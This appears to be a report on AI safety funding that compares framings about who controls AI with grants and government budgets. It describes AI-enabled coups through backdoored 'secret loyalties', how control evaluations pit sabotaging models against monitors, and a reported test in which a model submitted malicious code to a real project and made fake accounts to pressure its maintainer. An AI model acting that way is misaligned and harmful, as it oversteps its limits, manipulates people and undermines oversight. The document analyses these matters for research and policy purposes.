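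Officials could also get exclusive access to AI abilities and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup. Competition between AI companies makes this harder. But a lead of a few months may be enough if AI is speeding up AI research, and a rival company's model would help the defenders only if they knew they were under attack.

Finally, someone has to try to seize power. Most people who run armies or AI companies probably never would, but the argument requires only one who would, and a better chance of success might tempt people who wouldn't otherwise have considered it. The plotters would also need the AI to give them the power it had won, which one commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* jokingly said would suggest that alignment was working.

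Invented numbers can illustrate how much research could reduce the risk of a coup. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI becomes capable enough, a 20% chance that somebody well placed then attempts a coup, and a 30% chance that each of three ways of gaining control works: secret loyalties, open loyalty and exclusive access. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance of a successful coup is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.66, or about 7.9%. A perfect test for secret loyalties would lower this only to 6.1%, because the other two ways would remain. If a plot needed all three at once, the same test would prevent it.

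Seizing power might not require a coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) also covers private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Elected leaders may be the hardest to stop, because each step they take could be legal.

Most of the remedies in the Forethought paper are institutional. Under its proposals, AI companies would enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. Governments would adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Only the audits clearly depend on interpretability or evaluations. A donor who accepts the whole argument could reasonably fund lawyers and journalists before machine learning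 researchers.

### Research on hidden loyalties

Funders have mostly approached secret loyalties through research on backdoors. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, included backdoors among its eight favourite topics. The detailed guide to the call, *TAIS RFP*, asked researchers to assume an attacker with complete access to a model's weights, as an insider at an AI company might have. It preferred backdoors that respond to a kind of situation instead of a fixed phrase, and that make a model competently do something harmful. A backdoor that made a model help a plotter whenever it recognised a constitutional crisis would meet both conditions.

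The call was less useful for defending against such a plot. Open Philanthropy was most interested in catching a backdoor at the moment when something triggers it, and gave lower priority to telling a backdoored model from a clean one. But an auditor needs to tell them apart before an army deploys the model, because by the time a coup triggers the backdoor, the plotters may control the monitor too. Open Philanthropy's stated reason for the lower priority was difficulty, not its view of where the danger lies, though a funder chiefly worried about coups might have accepted a lower chance of success.

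Government money for backdoor research, such as IARPA's TrojAI programme, could produce tools that work regardless of who planted the backdoor, but a government may be slow to use them on systems its own officials ordered. Other philanthropic support for work on hidden loyalties is hard to isolate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $572,000 for IAPS, which later proposed defence research on subverted models. The money was for general support, so IAPS could have spent it on other work.

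### Two calls with different dangers

The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* invited proposals in 2024, a few months before Open Philanthropy's technical call. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

| | Future of Life Institute | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A few companies, governments or people gain too much power | AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them |
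| Topics | Publicly run AI, safe open release, legal remedies, income redistribution and others | 21 areas of technical research |
| Planned total | $1 million to $4 million | About $40 million over five months, possibly much more |
| Usual grant | $100,000 to $500,000 | $50,000 to $5 million |
| Awards | 13, of which nine have summaries and none has a stated amount | No breakdown by research area |

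Open Philanthropy grouped seven of its 21 research areas under model transparency, which is mostly interpretability, and control evaluations were also among its favourites. None of the nine projects that the Future of Life Institute describes is mainly about interpretability or control. Five are journalism, law or social science projects, including an investigation of AI companies' lobbying and a framework for antitrust cases that involve national security. The other four are at least partly technical. One of these, at the Canadian AI institute Mila, uses simulations to test defences against AI that manipulates public debate. Another is a system that would let publishers charge for each use of their data.

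The two calls are good evidence that framing and choice of subjects are associated, but weaker evidence that the framing caused the choice, because each funder designed its call around a problem it already cared about. The Future of Life Institute also included a system framing, describing a future in which uncontrolled superintelligence leaves no human in charge and warning applicants against dismissing the need for safe AI or transferring power to AI systems.

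One suggested grant topic was AI assistants loyal to individuals, as a counterweight to corporate power. The aim is to spread control of AI more widely, but the methods for making assistants loyal would probably come from alignment research. The same methods might also keep robots loyal to a president.

#### How a framing changed an experiment

Open Philanthropy's guide describes control evaluations, which are a more direct example of a framing that affects research. In a control evaluation, one team builds a system for getting useful work out of AI models that might be trying to sabotage that work, for example by having a trusted model or a person check the suspect model's code. An opposing team writes a strategy for the suspect model and tries to cause a specific harm before the first team stops it.

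Developers might distrust a model because it has read malicious instructions, been trained on poisoned data or developed goals of its own. Open Philanthropy thought control evaluations were relevant to all these dangers but was most interested in goals that arise by accident. It noted that this choice affects the method because the attacking team usually has to complete its sabotage before anyone catches it, which makes the defenders' job much easier than blocking malicious instructions.

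If a defence catches 95% of attempts, an outsider who can try 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%). But if developers stop using a model after its first failed attempt, a model that tries at the first opportunity has only a 5% chance of success. The same defence might therefore be adequate against a misaligned model but nearly useless against a persistent criminal. Two grants for "control" could pay for quite different experiments, depending on which threat the funder is worried about.

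### Sorting the grants

Totals for each funder from 2022 to 2026 are easier to find than totals for each kind of research. The funder totals in the table come mainly from Coefficient Giving, Manifund and a copy of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Funder and scope | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
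|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | – | – | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund: all causes | $16 million | $33 million | $41 million | $35 million | $63 million in the main round |
| Future of Life Institute: power concentration call | – | – | Up to $4 million | – | – |
| Schmidt Sciences: AI safety | – | – | – | $10 million | $20 million expected |

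Even these totals can mislead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant round grew by 76%, from $19.86 million in 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024) to $34.92 million in 2025. But the fund's total giving fell by about 15%, apparently because it had given another $21 million outside the round in 2024.

The next table sorts grants by what they pay for. A grant is listed under interpretability, evaluations or control research if most of the work it funds is in that area, whatever reason the funder gave. Other grants are listed under concentrated power if the funder wanted to stop a company, government or small group from gaining too much power. They are listed under competition with China if they concern China's rivalry or cooperation with other countries. General support counts only if the recipient works mainly on one subject.

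| Subject | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Unknown | $0.28 million (Timaeus) | None described |
| Evaluations | About $19 million in 2024; up to $68 million over three years from 2026 (Epoch AI) | $1.68 million (METR and Palisade Research) | None described |
| Control research | More than $70 million over two years from 2026 (Redwood Research) | None identified | None described |
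| Concentrated power | Unknown | Up to $0.10 million (Forethought) | Up to $4 million (13 grants) |
| Competition with China | Unknown | $0.72 million (Oxford China Policy Lab) | Doctoral fellowships, total unknown |

The amounts for the Survival and Flourishing Fund total only 8% of its 2025 round. Nearly all its grants were for general support, and many recipients do several kinds of work. Schmidt Sciences has no column because Manifund gives only a total for the foundation's 27 grants in 2025. The foundation also pays for AI2050 fellowships. ELLIS (2026), a European research network, counts 28 fellows in the latest group but gives no amounts. The fellows' subjects extend well beyond safety.

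The $19 million figure for Coefficient's evaluation grants comes from an analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. The analysis found $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024 in Coefficient's database and classed 68% of that money as evaluations or benchmarking. Coefficient reports $168 million for that year, but its total includes security and fieldbuilding, and the database may have lacked some grants at the time of the analysis. The 68% share may therefore not apply to the other $140 million.

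Single entries can be confusing too. Longterm Wiki's record *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* lists a $444,000 grant for testing whether models understand their own situation, but its description says that three grants for this research, to three organisations, totalled $408,971. Coefficient updated the amount in September 2025, apparently without changing the description, so this one grant now looks larger than all three combined.

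#### A grant that is hard to classify

The Future of Life Institute gave one of its 13 awards to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) for research on safeguards that users cannot easily remove from open-weight models. The danger here comes from whoever controls the model, because a trusted user would leave the safeguards in place and an obedient model would help a malicious user who had removed them. However, the controller in this case is a criminal or terrorist, not a company with too much power.

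The institute, however, funded the work because open models could spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies, but only if releasing them is safe. The work is not mainly interpretability, evaluations or control research, so this report classifies the grant by the funder's reason, which puts it under concentrated power. A database sorted by technical subject alone would probably list it under misuse or security.

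CAIS will also use the money to run its own call for proposals. The projects it funds might include evaluations of safeguards, and the recipients might report the same dollars as new funding. The award to Formation Research is also mixed, covering both a benchmark for AI systems and forecasts of how a small group could keep power for a very long time.

### The Freedom Track

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks some of its evaluators to think specifically about powerful people. In 2024, it added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track to its main competition. Its *S-Process Tracks* describes AI as "a force-multiplier for those who wish to control others", and defines freedom partly as the absence of arbitrary interference by people in power. If controller framings like this one draw money away from research on misaligned AI, the Freedom Track should have funded less of that research.

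The fund expected the track's three evaluators to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they recommended $13.99 million. Their largest listed recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's president, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a clear example of system framing. Forethought, which published the paper on coups, got $6,000 from the Freedom Track and $66,000 from the Main Track.

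The large sum may have a procedural explanation. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were evaluators on the Main Track and presumably could not judge their own institute, which left other evaluators to support it. Most of MIRI's money was a matching pledge, so it depended on donations from elsewhere. But the Freedom Track also recommended $1 million for PIBBSS, which draws on biology and social science to study intelligent systems, and $689,000 for the group Alignment in Complex Systems. The evaluators' own beliefs about AI seem to have mattered more than the track's name.

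The Freedom Track's size depends on which grants are counted. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, less than a tenth of what the track's evaluators recommended. Another $10.71 million went to applicants who chose both freedom and fairness. The fund warned that evaluators had crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that its totals for each track were less meaningful than usual.

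### New funders in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new entrant. Manifund lists no AI safety giving by the foundation in 2025 and estimates $250 million for 2026. Manifund made this estimate after the foundation announced $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all its causes. The foundation's AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Some of the model safety money could pay for interpretability or control research, but the foundation's grants could just as easily favour protection against malicious users.

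Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropies, funds work more closely related to the worry about concentrated power. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for several organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, for work on civil rights, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, for helping communities influence AI. These recipients mostly work on advocacy, law and accountability, so the money adds little to the three kinds of technical research, even though the coalition's announced grants total more than four times the maximum for the Future of Life Institute's call.

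Another funding call, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), treats the concentration of AI in the United States and China as the problem. Astralis and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, offer about $10 million for work on how other countries can make AI safer. They suggest that these countries could evaluate AI systems independently or check that the United States and China were keeping an agreement. Concern about who controls AI might therefore lead funders to pay for evaluations. According to Manifund, Macroscopic also expects to raise its AI safety giving from $30 million in 2025 to $100 million in 2026, with a focus on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems.

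The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computers and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. Foresight justifies the programme by citing the risk that computing power, talent and decisions will become too centralised. This concern affects where people work more than what they study, since a researcher could do the same interpretability project in a decentralised hub or at a large university.

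Philanthropic money for relations with China often pays for talks instead of research. Longview Philanthropy reports in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it supported discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control, along with evaluations of whether AI could help people misuse biology.

### Whether the new grants displaced technical research

Power-concentration grants were too small to have displaced much technical work across the field. If the Future of Life Institute had spent its full $4 million and would otherwise have given all of it to technical research, the loss would have equalled about 2% of what Coefficient committed in 2024. The new grants from Humanity AI and the planned $10 million for middle powers total about $28 million, less than 3% of the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

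Displacement within a single funder is more plausible. The Future of Life Institute's later call, *Multistakeholder engagement for safe and prosperous AI*, offered up to $5 million for public education and organising. It had little to offer a laboratory working on interpretability or control, although the institute's earlier call on concentrated power had paid for some technical projects. But at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both the Freedom Track and the Main Track exceeded their planned totals in 2025.

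Coefficient's budgets for policy and technical work have grown together. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists six areas covered by its call for governance proposals, including law and international policy. The call closed in January 2026, according to *Request for Proposals*, Granted AI's copy of Coefficient's notice. Coefficient wanted its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps, but it still expected governance funding to rise that year.

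Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work. A grantmaker who spends a month investigating a project on coups cannot spend that month on an interpretability project. A shift in focus toward who controls AI could therefore displace technical grants even while the technical budget grew. Spending may be the wrong measure of this effect, and published records would not include the proposals that nobody had time to read.

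#### Gaps left by governments

Philanthropies have filled several gaps in public funding, but mostly not the gap in funding for research on concentrated power. Redwood Research, which cannot lead a project in AI Forge, gets about $35 million a year from Coefficient, more than twice the highest rough estimate of what AI Forge spends on all its university awards. Open Philanthropy also put interpretability near the centre of its 2025 call, while none of the 11 known summaries from NSF's 2023 programme mentions it.

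Britain's AI Security Institute is unlikely to run another Alignment Project round in 2026. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, now leads Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole fund. That grant may have made a second public round seem less necessary, or Irving may have wanted to work on a larger scale than a government institute could support.

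Philanthropies and governments both support evaluations of AI misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropies. The fund has recently supported tests of whether AI agents can carry out cyber-attacks or help cause large-scale harm, which the US and UK institutes also study.

Governments left a larger gap in research on how to limit the people who operate AI. Neither NSF's 2023 call nor AI Forge covers this research. The Future of Life Institute's awards begin to fill the gap by funding journalism and the study of surveillance law, but none of the nine described projects would build an AI system that refuses a terrible order from its lawful operator, or help an auditor find out whether a system is secretly loyal to someone.

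### The influence of the funders

Philanthropies that warn about concentrated power hold considerable power themselves over AI safety research. By Manifund's rough estimates for the funders it lists, Coefficient will provide more than half of the field's philanthropic money in 2026. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him start an institute. Fast decisions help applicants, but they also mean that a few people's opinions about where the danger lies can affect the whole field.

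The funders also influence public debate. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was funding coverage of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2025. Philanthropies also helped set the goals of NSF's 2023 safety programme. A critic could fairly worry that the same donors pay for the research, the reporting on it and some of the advice governments receive about it.

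The circle of experts is also small. Davidson, the coup paper's lead author, used to work at Open Philanthropy and the UK institute, and he sits on the board of Epoch AI, which Coefficient funds. Such ties make it harder to treat agreement between a funder, a government institute and a research group as three independent opinions. They are not evidence of wrongdoing, and people who know a subject well tend to know each other.

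Coefficient Giving's best answer to concerns about concentrated power is that it is bringing in more donors. It reports that it directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the year before and about a fifth of the roughly $1 billion it gave to all causes. This makes it less dependent on one couple's fortune but does not necessarily reduce its influence, because the new donors rely on the same staff to choose the grants.

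The Survival and Flourishing Fund involves more people in its grant decisions, with twelve evaluators in 2025. Its matching pledges were meant to make recipients less dependent on the fund. But Jaan Tallinn still supplied the money, decided how much weight to give each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts.

The funders' wealth also depends on the industry they hope to make safer. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), one of Manifund's founders suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily invested in AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if AI companies lost 80% of their value. Anthropic had gone public by the time Chen's post appeared in November.

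Donors' links to the AI industry could make them reluctant to fund research that might slow the companies down. The evidence so far is mixed. Money with such links can evidently support scrutiny of the industry, since Coefficient funds Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days.

Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund can leave a research subject without money, but they do not control AI in the strict sense because they do not direct any AI system. The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it owns a large part of a company that builds some of the most capable systems. The four subjects in its AI resilience programme do not include the danger that such a company might gain too much power.

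## Other causes that could explain the same changes

Since 2024, funders have changed both how they describe the danger of AI and what they spend on safety research. If the new descriptions caused the change in spending, funders would have spent the money differently without them. We can't observe what would have happened in that case, but we can make predictions based on other likely causes and test some of them against budget documents.

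| Possible cause | What it predicts that framing does not |
|---|---|
| A change of government | Budgets for unrelated subjects change at the same time |
| General cuts to science | Safety research shrinks along with everything else, however funders describe it |
| Advances in AI capability | Funders with different framings all spend more, soon after striking results |
| Congressional preferences | Lawmakers who use the White House's language still fund different things |
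| Safety spending by companies | Public money retreats from work that companies will pay for |

### AI, quantum science and biotechnology

In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, NIST put AI, quantum science and biotechnology in one programme and described the country as fighting for global leadership in all three. If such language attracted money, all three should have gained, but the request would increase funding only for AI.

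| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change from 2027 base | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million | +28% | +43% |
| Quantum science | $62.0 million | $90.0 million | $62.0 million | −32% | 0% |
| Biotechnology | $41.1 million | $57.4 million | $38.0 million | −35% | −8% |

Together, the three fields would lose 16% of their base, which is the 2026 amount plus an adjustment for inflation. The rest of NIST's research, excluding projects that Congress added, would lose 15%, so being part of the contest for global leadership would give the three fields no advantage on average. Cybersecurity, which NIST put in a different programme, would lose only 5%.

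In 2026 Congress gave NIST's laboratories $13.3 million less than in 2025, excluding earmarks. Gates and Szakal explained that NIST would protect funding for critical and emerging technologies and spread the cut across its other work. Funding for AI, quantum science and biotechnology rose by 32%, although AI gained the least. Rivalry language therefore accompanied large increases for quantum science and biotechnology in 2026 and a request for large cuts the next year.

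The cut to quantum funding is partly explained by the 45% increase just before it. The White House wanted to return quantum funding to exactly its 2025 level, so the cut largely reverses that increase. But returning AI funding to its 2025 level would have given it $51.0 million instead of $73.0 million.

The kind of spending also differs. Quantum science and biotechnology would keep all their posts, and 42% of the quantum cut would come from grants to outsiders. The AI increase would create 34 posts and pay for very few grants. An administration that simply wanted to give less money to universities might have made both choices, so the US institute's small grant budget would be stronger evidence of how officials see AI if NIST were treating other fields more generously.

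AI also changes faster than the other two fields. Unlike most quantum measurements, an evaluation of a language model goes out of date with the next release. NIST justified the increase for AI partly by "rapidly expanding demands" on the institute and by the pace of AI development in private companies. It gave no comparable reason to spend more on the other two fields, and explained both cuts with the same sentence about cost-effectiveness.

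The last difference is the most favorable to the framing explanation. For AI, NIST named particular threats, such as cyberattacks, but for quantum science and biotechnology it mentioned competition only in general terms. Perhaps talk of winning does little to increase a budget, while a specific account of what a hostile state or criminal could do is more persuasive. A comparison of only three fields cannot separate this possible effect from that of the technology's speed.

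Fear of rivals may also increase spending mostly on things other than research. The White House asked for $215 million more for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026) lists this as a 92% increase. It is 13 times the increase for AI at NIST. If the concern is who controls AI, the most direct remedy is to keep the technology away from rivals, which requires inspectors more than scientists.

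### A new government and smaller science budgets

When a new administration cuts AI research, the cuts can be part of wider budget reductions, which someone looking only at AI could mistake for a judgement about AI. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting NIST's total budget by $325 million. More than half of that would have come from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers, and the technology news site MeriTalk reported that the research cuts would affect cybersecurity, privacy and physical infrastructure.

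A change of government does less to explain differences between two budget requests from the same administration. NIST used nearly the same language about American dominance in AI in its requests for 2026 and 2027, but asked for an increase only in the second. Between the two requests, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which NIST cited as a reason for the increase, and AI models became much more capable.

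Britain is a useful comparison because its framing changed without a change of government. The Labour government had run the AI Safety Institute for seven months before renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The change of government in Washington might still have mattered, since Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name less than a month after President Trump took office.

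General cuts to science explain the changes in university grants better than framing does. The White House's request for NASA, NSF and two small science offices was $22.7 billion for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and $22.8 billion for 2027 (James). The House Science Committee says the 2027 request would reduce the share of NSF proposals that win funding from 18% to 7%. At that rate, a good proposal on misaligned AI would have a much smaller chance of funding even if NSF brought back its 2023 safety programme unchanged.

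A favoured field can still lose money when its agency's budget shrinks fast enough. AI is better protected than most subjects at NSF, and would get about 17% of the requested budget, compared with about 7% in 2024. But the budget would be less than half as large, and NSF would spend less on each of AI, quantum science and biotechnology than it planned for 2025, although all three are stated priorities of the White House science office.

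Some new rules that don't mention AI could still change safety research. Government-wide guidance that NIST plans to follow would bar grant holders from spending federal money on publishing results unless a law required it or an agency approved it in advance. An executive order from August 2025 also requires senior appointees to review discretionary grants. If federally funded evaluators publish less in 2027, these rules would be a simpler explanation than secrecy about China.

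The administration may also be enthusiastic about AI. In July 2026, the White House's senior science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Meanwhile, the government was pledging $5 billion for using AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is about 300 times the increase NIST wants for the institute. Officials who expect AI to transform science could want better tests of it without being especially afraid of anyone who might control it.

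### The same language in Congress, with different budgets

Congress and the White House both talk about beating China, which makes their disagreements over money informative.

| | White House, 2026 | Enacted, 2026 | White House, 2027 | House committee, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST in total | $831.9 million | $1,847.1 million | $853.9 million | $1,299.8 million |
| Laboratory research without earmarks | $707.2 million | $843.9 million | $729.2 million | $725.4 million |
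| Quantum science | – | $90.0 million | $62.0 million | At least the 2026 level |
| The US institute | No separate figure | Up to $10 million | $27 million | Up to $15 million |

When it promoted its 2027 bill, the House Appropriations Committee listed investment in AI and quantum technology under a heading about countering China, which the White House could also have used. But in its detailed report, the committee protected quantum science from any cut and gave the institute little more than half of what the White House wanted (House Appropriations Committee, 2026).

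The committee had to choose between programs because its total for laboratory research was almost the same as the White House's. Protecting quantum science costs $28 million more than the White House planned to spend on it. Giving the institute $12 million less would cover under half of that, so other NIST research would have to lose about $20 million. Either the committee or the White House could cite rivalry with China to justify its choices.

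The Senate applied this language even more broadly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents research on quantum science, AI, weather and climate as serving American competitiveness. Because that justification covers weather research as well as AI, it can't explain why anyone would fund one before the other. The two chambers also differ on science funding in general. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate committee, unlike the House, proposed modest increases for NSF and for science at NASA.

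One part of the House report does suggest that concern about who controls AI changed what the institute would fund. The committee told NIST to use some of the $15 million for a grant programme on hardware security and on verifying the location of AI chips. Location checks could help officials notice when smugglers have taken chips to a rival state, but they would contribute almost nothing to understanding how a model behaves. The committee set no amount for the programme, but if it cost $5 million, the institute would have the same $10 million as before for everything else. Its 50% increase could therefore include no extra money for evaluating AI.

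Congress's treatment of NIST in 2026 is easier to explain by Congress's own habits. In its summary of that year's bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee highlighted its rejection of a $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work. The White House had proposed no particular cut to AI at NIST, and NIST had promised to invest in AI while shrinking other work, so Congress mainly protected the rest of the agency.

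Much of what Congress wants from NIST is unrelated to China or AI. For 2027, the House committee set aside $274.6 million of the research account for particular projects, 18 times its limit for the institute. It also offered up to $8 million to train emergency workers to fly drones. With hundreds of decisions like these, it is hard to isolate the effect of a framing on a sum as small as $5 million.

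### Capability results and a test that went wrong

If advances in AI explained the changes in funding, budgets should have grown soon after the most alarming results, whatever framing each funder preferred. The main events so far show little evidence of this pattern.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain replaces "safety" with "security" in its institute's name | Framing |
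| June 2025 | The US institute gets a new name and mandate | Framing |
| October 2025 | Britain plans £60 million a year for its institute from 2026–27 | Funding |
| January 2026 | Congress allows the US institute up to $10 million | Funding |
| April 2026 | NIST requests $16 million more for the institute | Funding |
| April 2026 | An AI model first takes over a small simulated network in British tests | Capability |
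| May 2026 | The House committee backs up to $15 million | Funding |
| July 2026 | A model attacks a real software project during a British test | Incident |
| September 2026 | Congress extends 2026 funding levels | Funding |
| September 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" | Framing |
| December 2026 | The UK institute reports that two models beat its hardest simulated network | Capability |

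The cyber results improved a great deal in eight months. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network. By 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models took over a hardened network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The tests had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-defended company might resist these attacks better.

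In July, during a test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

These events could lead an official to focus on either who controls AI or the system itself. A model that breaks into networks on request is dangerous mainly because of who might make the request. In the July test, the controller was a government safety institute that had not asked for an attack on a stranger's project, so the danger came largely from the system. But the institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and stricter precautions might have prevented the attack. It is hard to blame the controller for what happened when the institute replayed the scenario,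 because the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person.

Advances in AI capability might change both safety research budgets and how people frame the question of who controls AI. For example, if a test of an AI model's cyber capabilities frightened both a speechwriter and a budget officer, the speech and the budget would change in the same month even though neither influenced the other.

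The timing of the American budget decisions doesn't fit this explanation, at least for the events in the table. Gates and Szakal showed that by 27 March the Commerce Department had completed its part of the 2027 request and the White House was reviewing it, so the April cyber result could have affected only the last stage. NIST argued in general terms about the pace of private development and cited no test or incident. The House Appropriations Committee raised the institute's limit the month after the April result, but it gave the importance of standards and testing for advanced AI as its reason, and it too cited no event.

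Congress had another chance in the summer. According to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026), the Senate voted 90 to 6 in early August to continue the previous year's funding, and the House agreed in September by 370 to 48. Temporary funding laws can make exceptions for urgent needs. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*, which describes a July draft, lists exceptions for food assistance, disaster relief and firefighters' pay, among others, but none for NIST or AI. The draft also barred agencies from using the money to start new activities, which would rule out the grant programme on chips for the time being.

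This doesn't show that Congress would ignore a warning, because both votes came before the UK institute published its account of the July incident in October. The result for its hardest network came two months after that. The final 2027 spending law will be a fairer test. If Congress gives the US institute more than the House committee's $15 million and cites cyberattacks by AI, advances in capability will look like a better explanation than any choice of words.

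The 2026 results don't explain British decisions well either. The government set the UK institute's planned budget in October 2025, before any of those results. In August, the month after its own test went wrong, the institute still considered a second round of alignment grants unlikely that year.

The capability explanation fits philanthropy best. Coefficient Giving expects to commit nearly three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, and nothing in its funding calls suggests that it now frames safety around who controls AI. It can also respond to a new result much faster than Congress can. But rapid progress in AI makes donors with shares in AI companies richer as well as more worried, so a rise in giving after an impressive new model could reflect either greater wealth or greater concern.

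### Whether companies will take over the cost

Companies appear to spend several times as much on safety research as governments do. If each company safety researcher costs $1 million to $2 million a year, as assumed earlier, the increase NIST wants for its institute would pay for eight to 16 of them. Modest hiring at one AI company could therefore outweigh the largest change in public funding for American evaluations.

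*What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

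The accord could shift substantial costs from taxpayers to companies. If each of the six companies spent $5 million a year on auditors, they would spend $30 million in total, more than all the spending NIST has planned for the institute in 2027. Some of the money might not be new, because several of these companies already employ safety researchers and could count them towards the promised teams.

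But the accord can't explain any budget decision described so far, because NIST asked for its increase five months before the signing and the House committee offered $15 million four months before. If Congress settles on $15 million, that won't be evidence that auditors replaced public testing, since the committee chose the figure before anyone promised to hire auditors.

If companies take over part of the work, the institute will probably test fewer American models and spend more of its time on Chinese ones, which no American company has much reason to audit. An observer might attribute this shift to the administration's fear of China, when the cause was that someone else had started paying for the domestic tests. The institute's published evaluations already lean toward Chinese models, but they did so before the accord.

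The accord might also increase the demand for public research. Auditors need standards to check against, and the quality of a standard for containing an AI agent depends on the tests behind it. NIST has long done this sort of work, and a company has little reason to pay for a measurement method that its competitors can use for free.

Audits are also a poor substitute for much of the research that governments fund. An auditor can confirm that a company monitors its agents, but doesn't have to find out why a model attacked a stranger's software project. Auditors usually report to the client that pays them, which may keep the findings private. NIST plans to publish more evaluations of frontier models, but if companies paid for these evaluations instead, outside researchers might never see the results.
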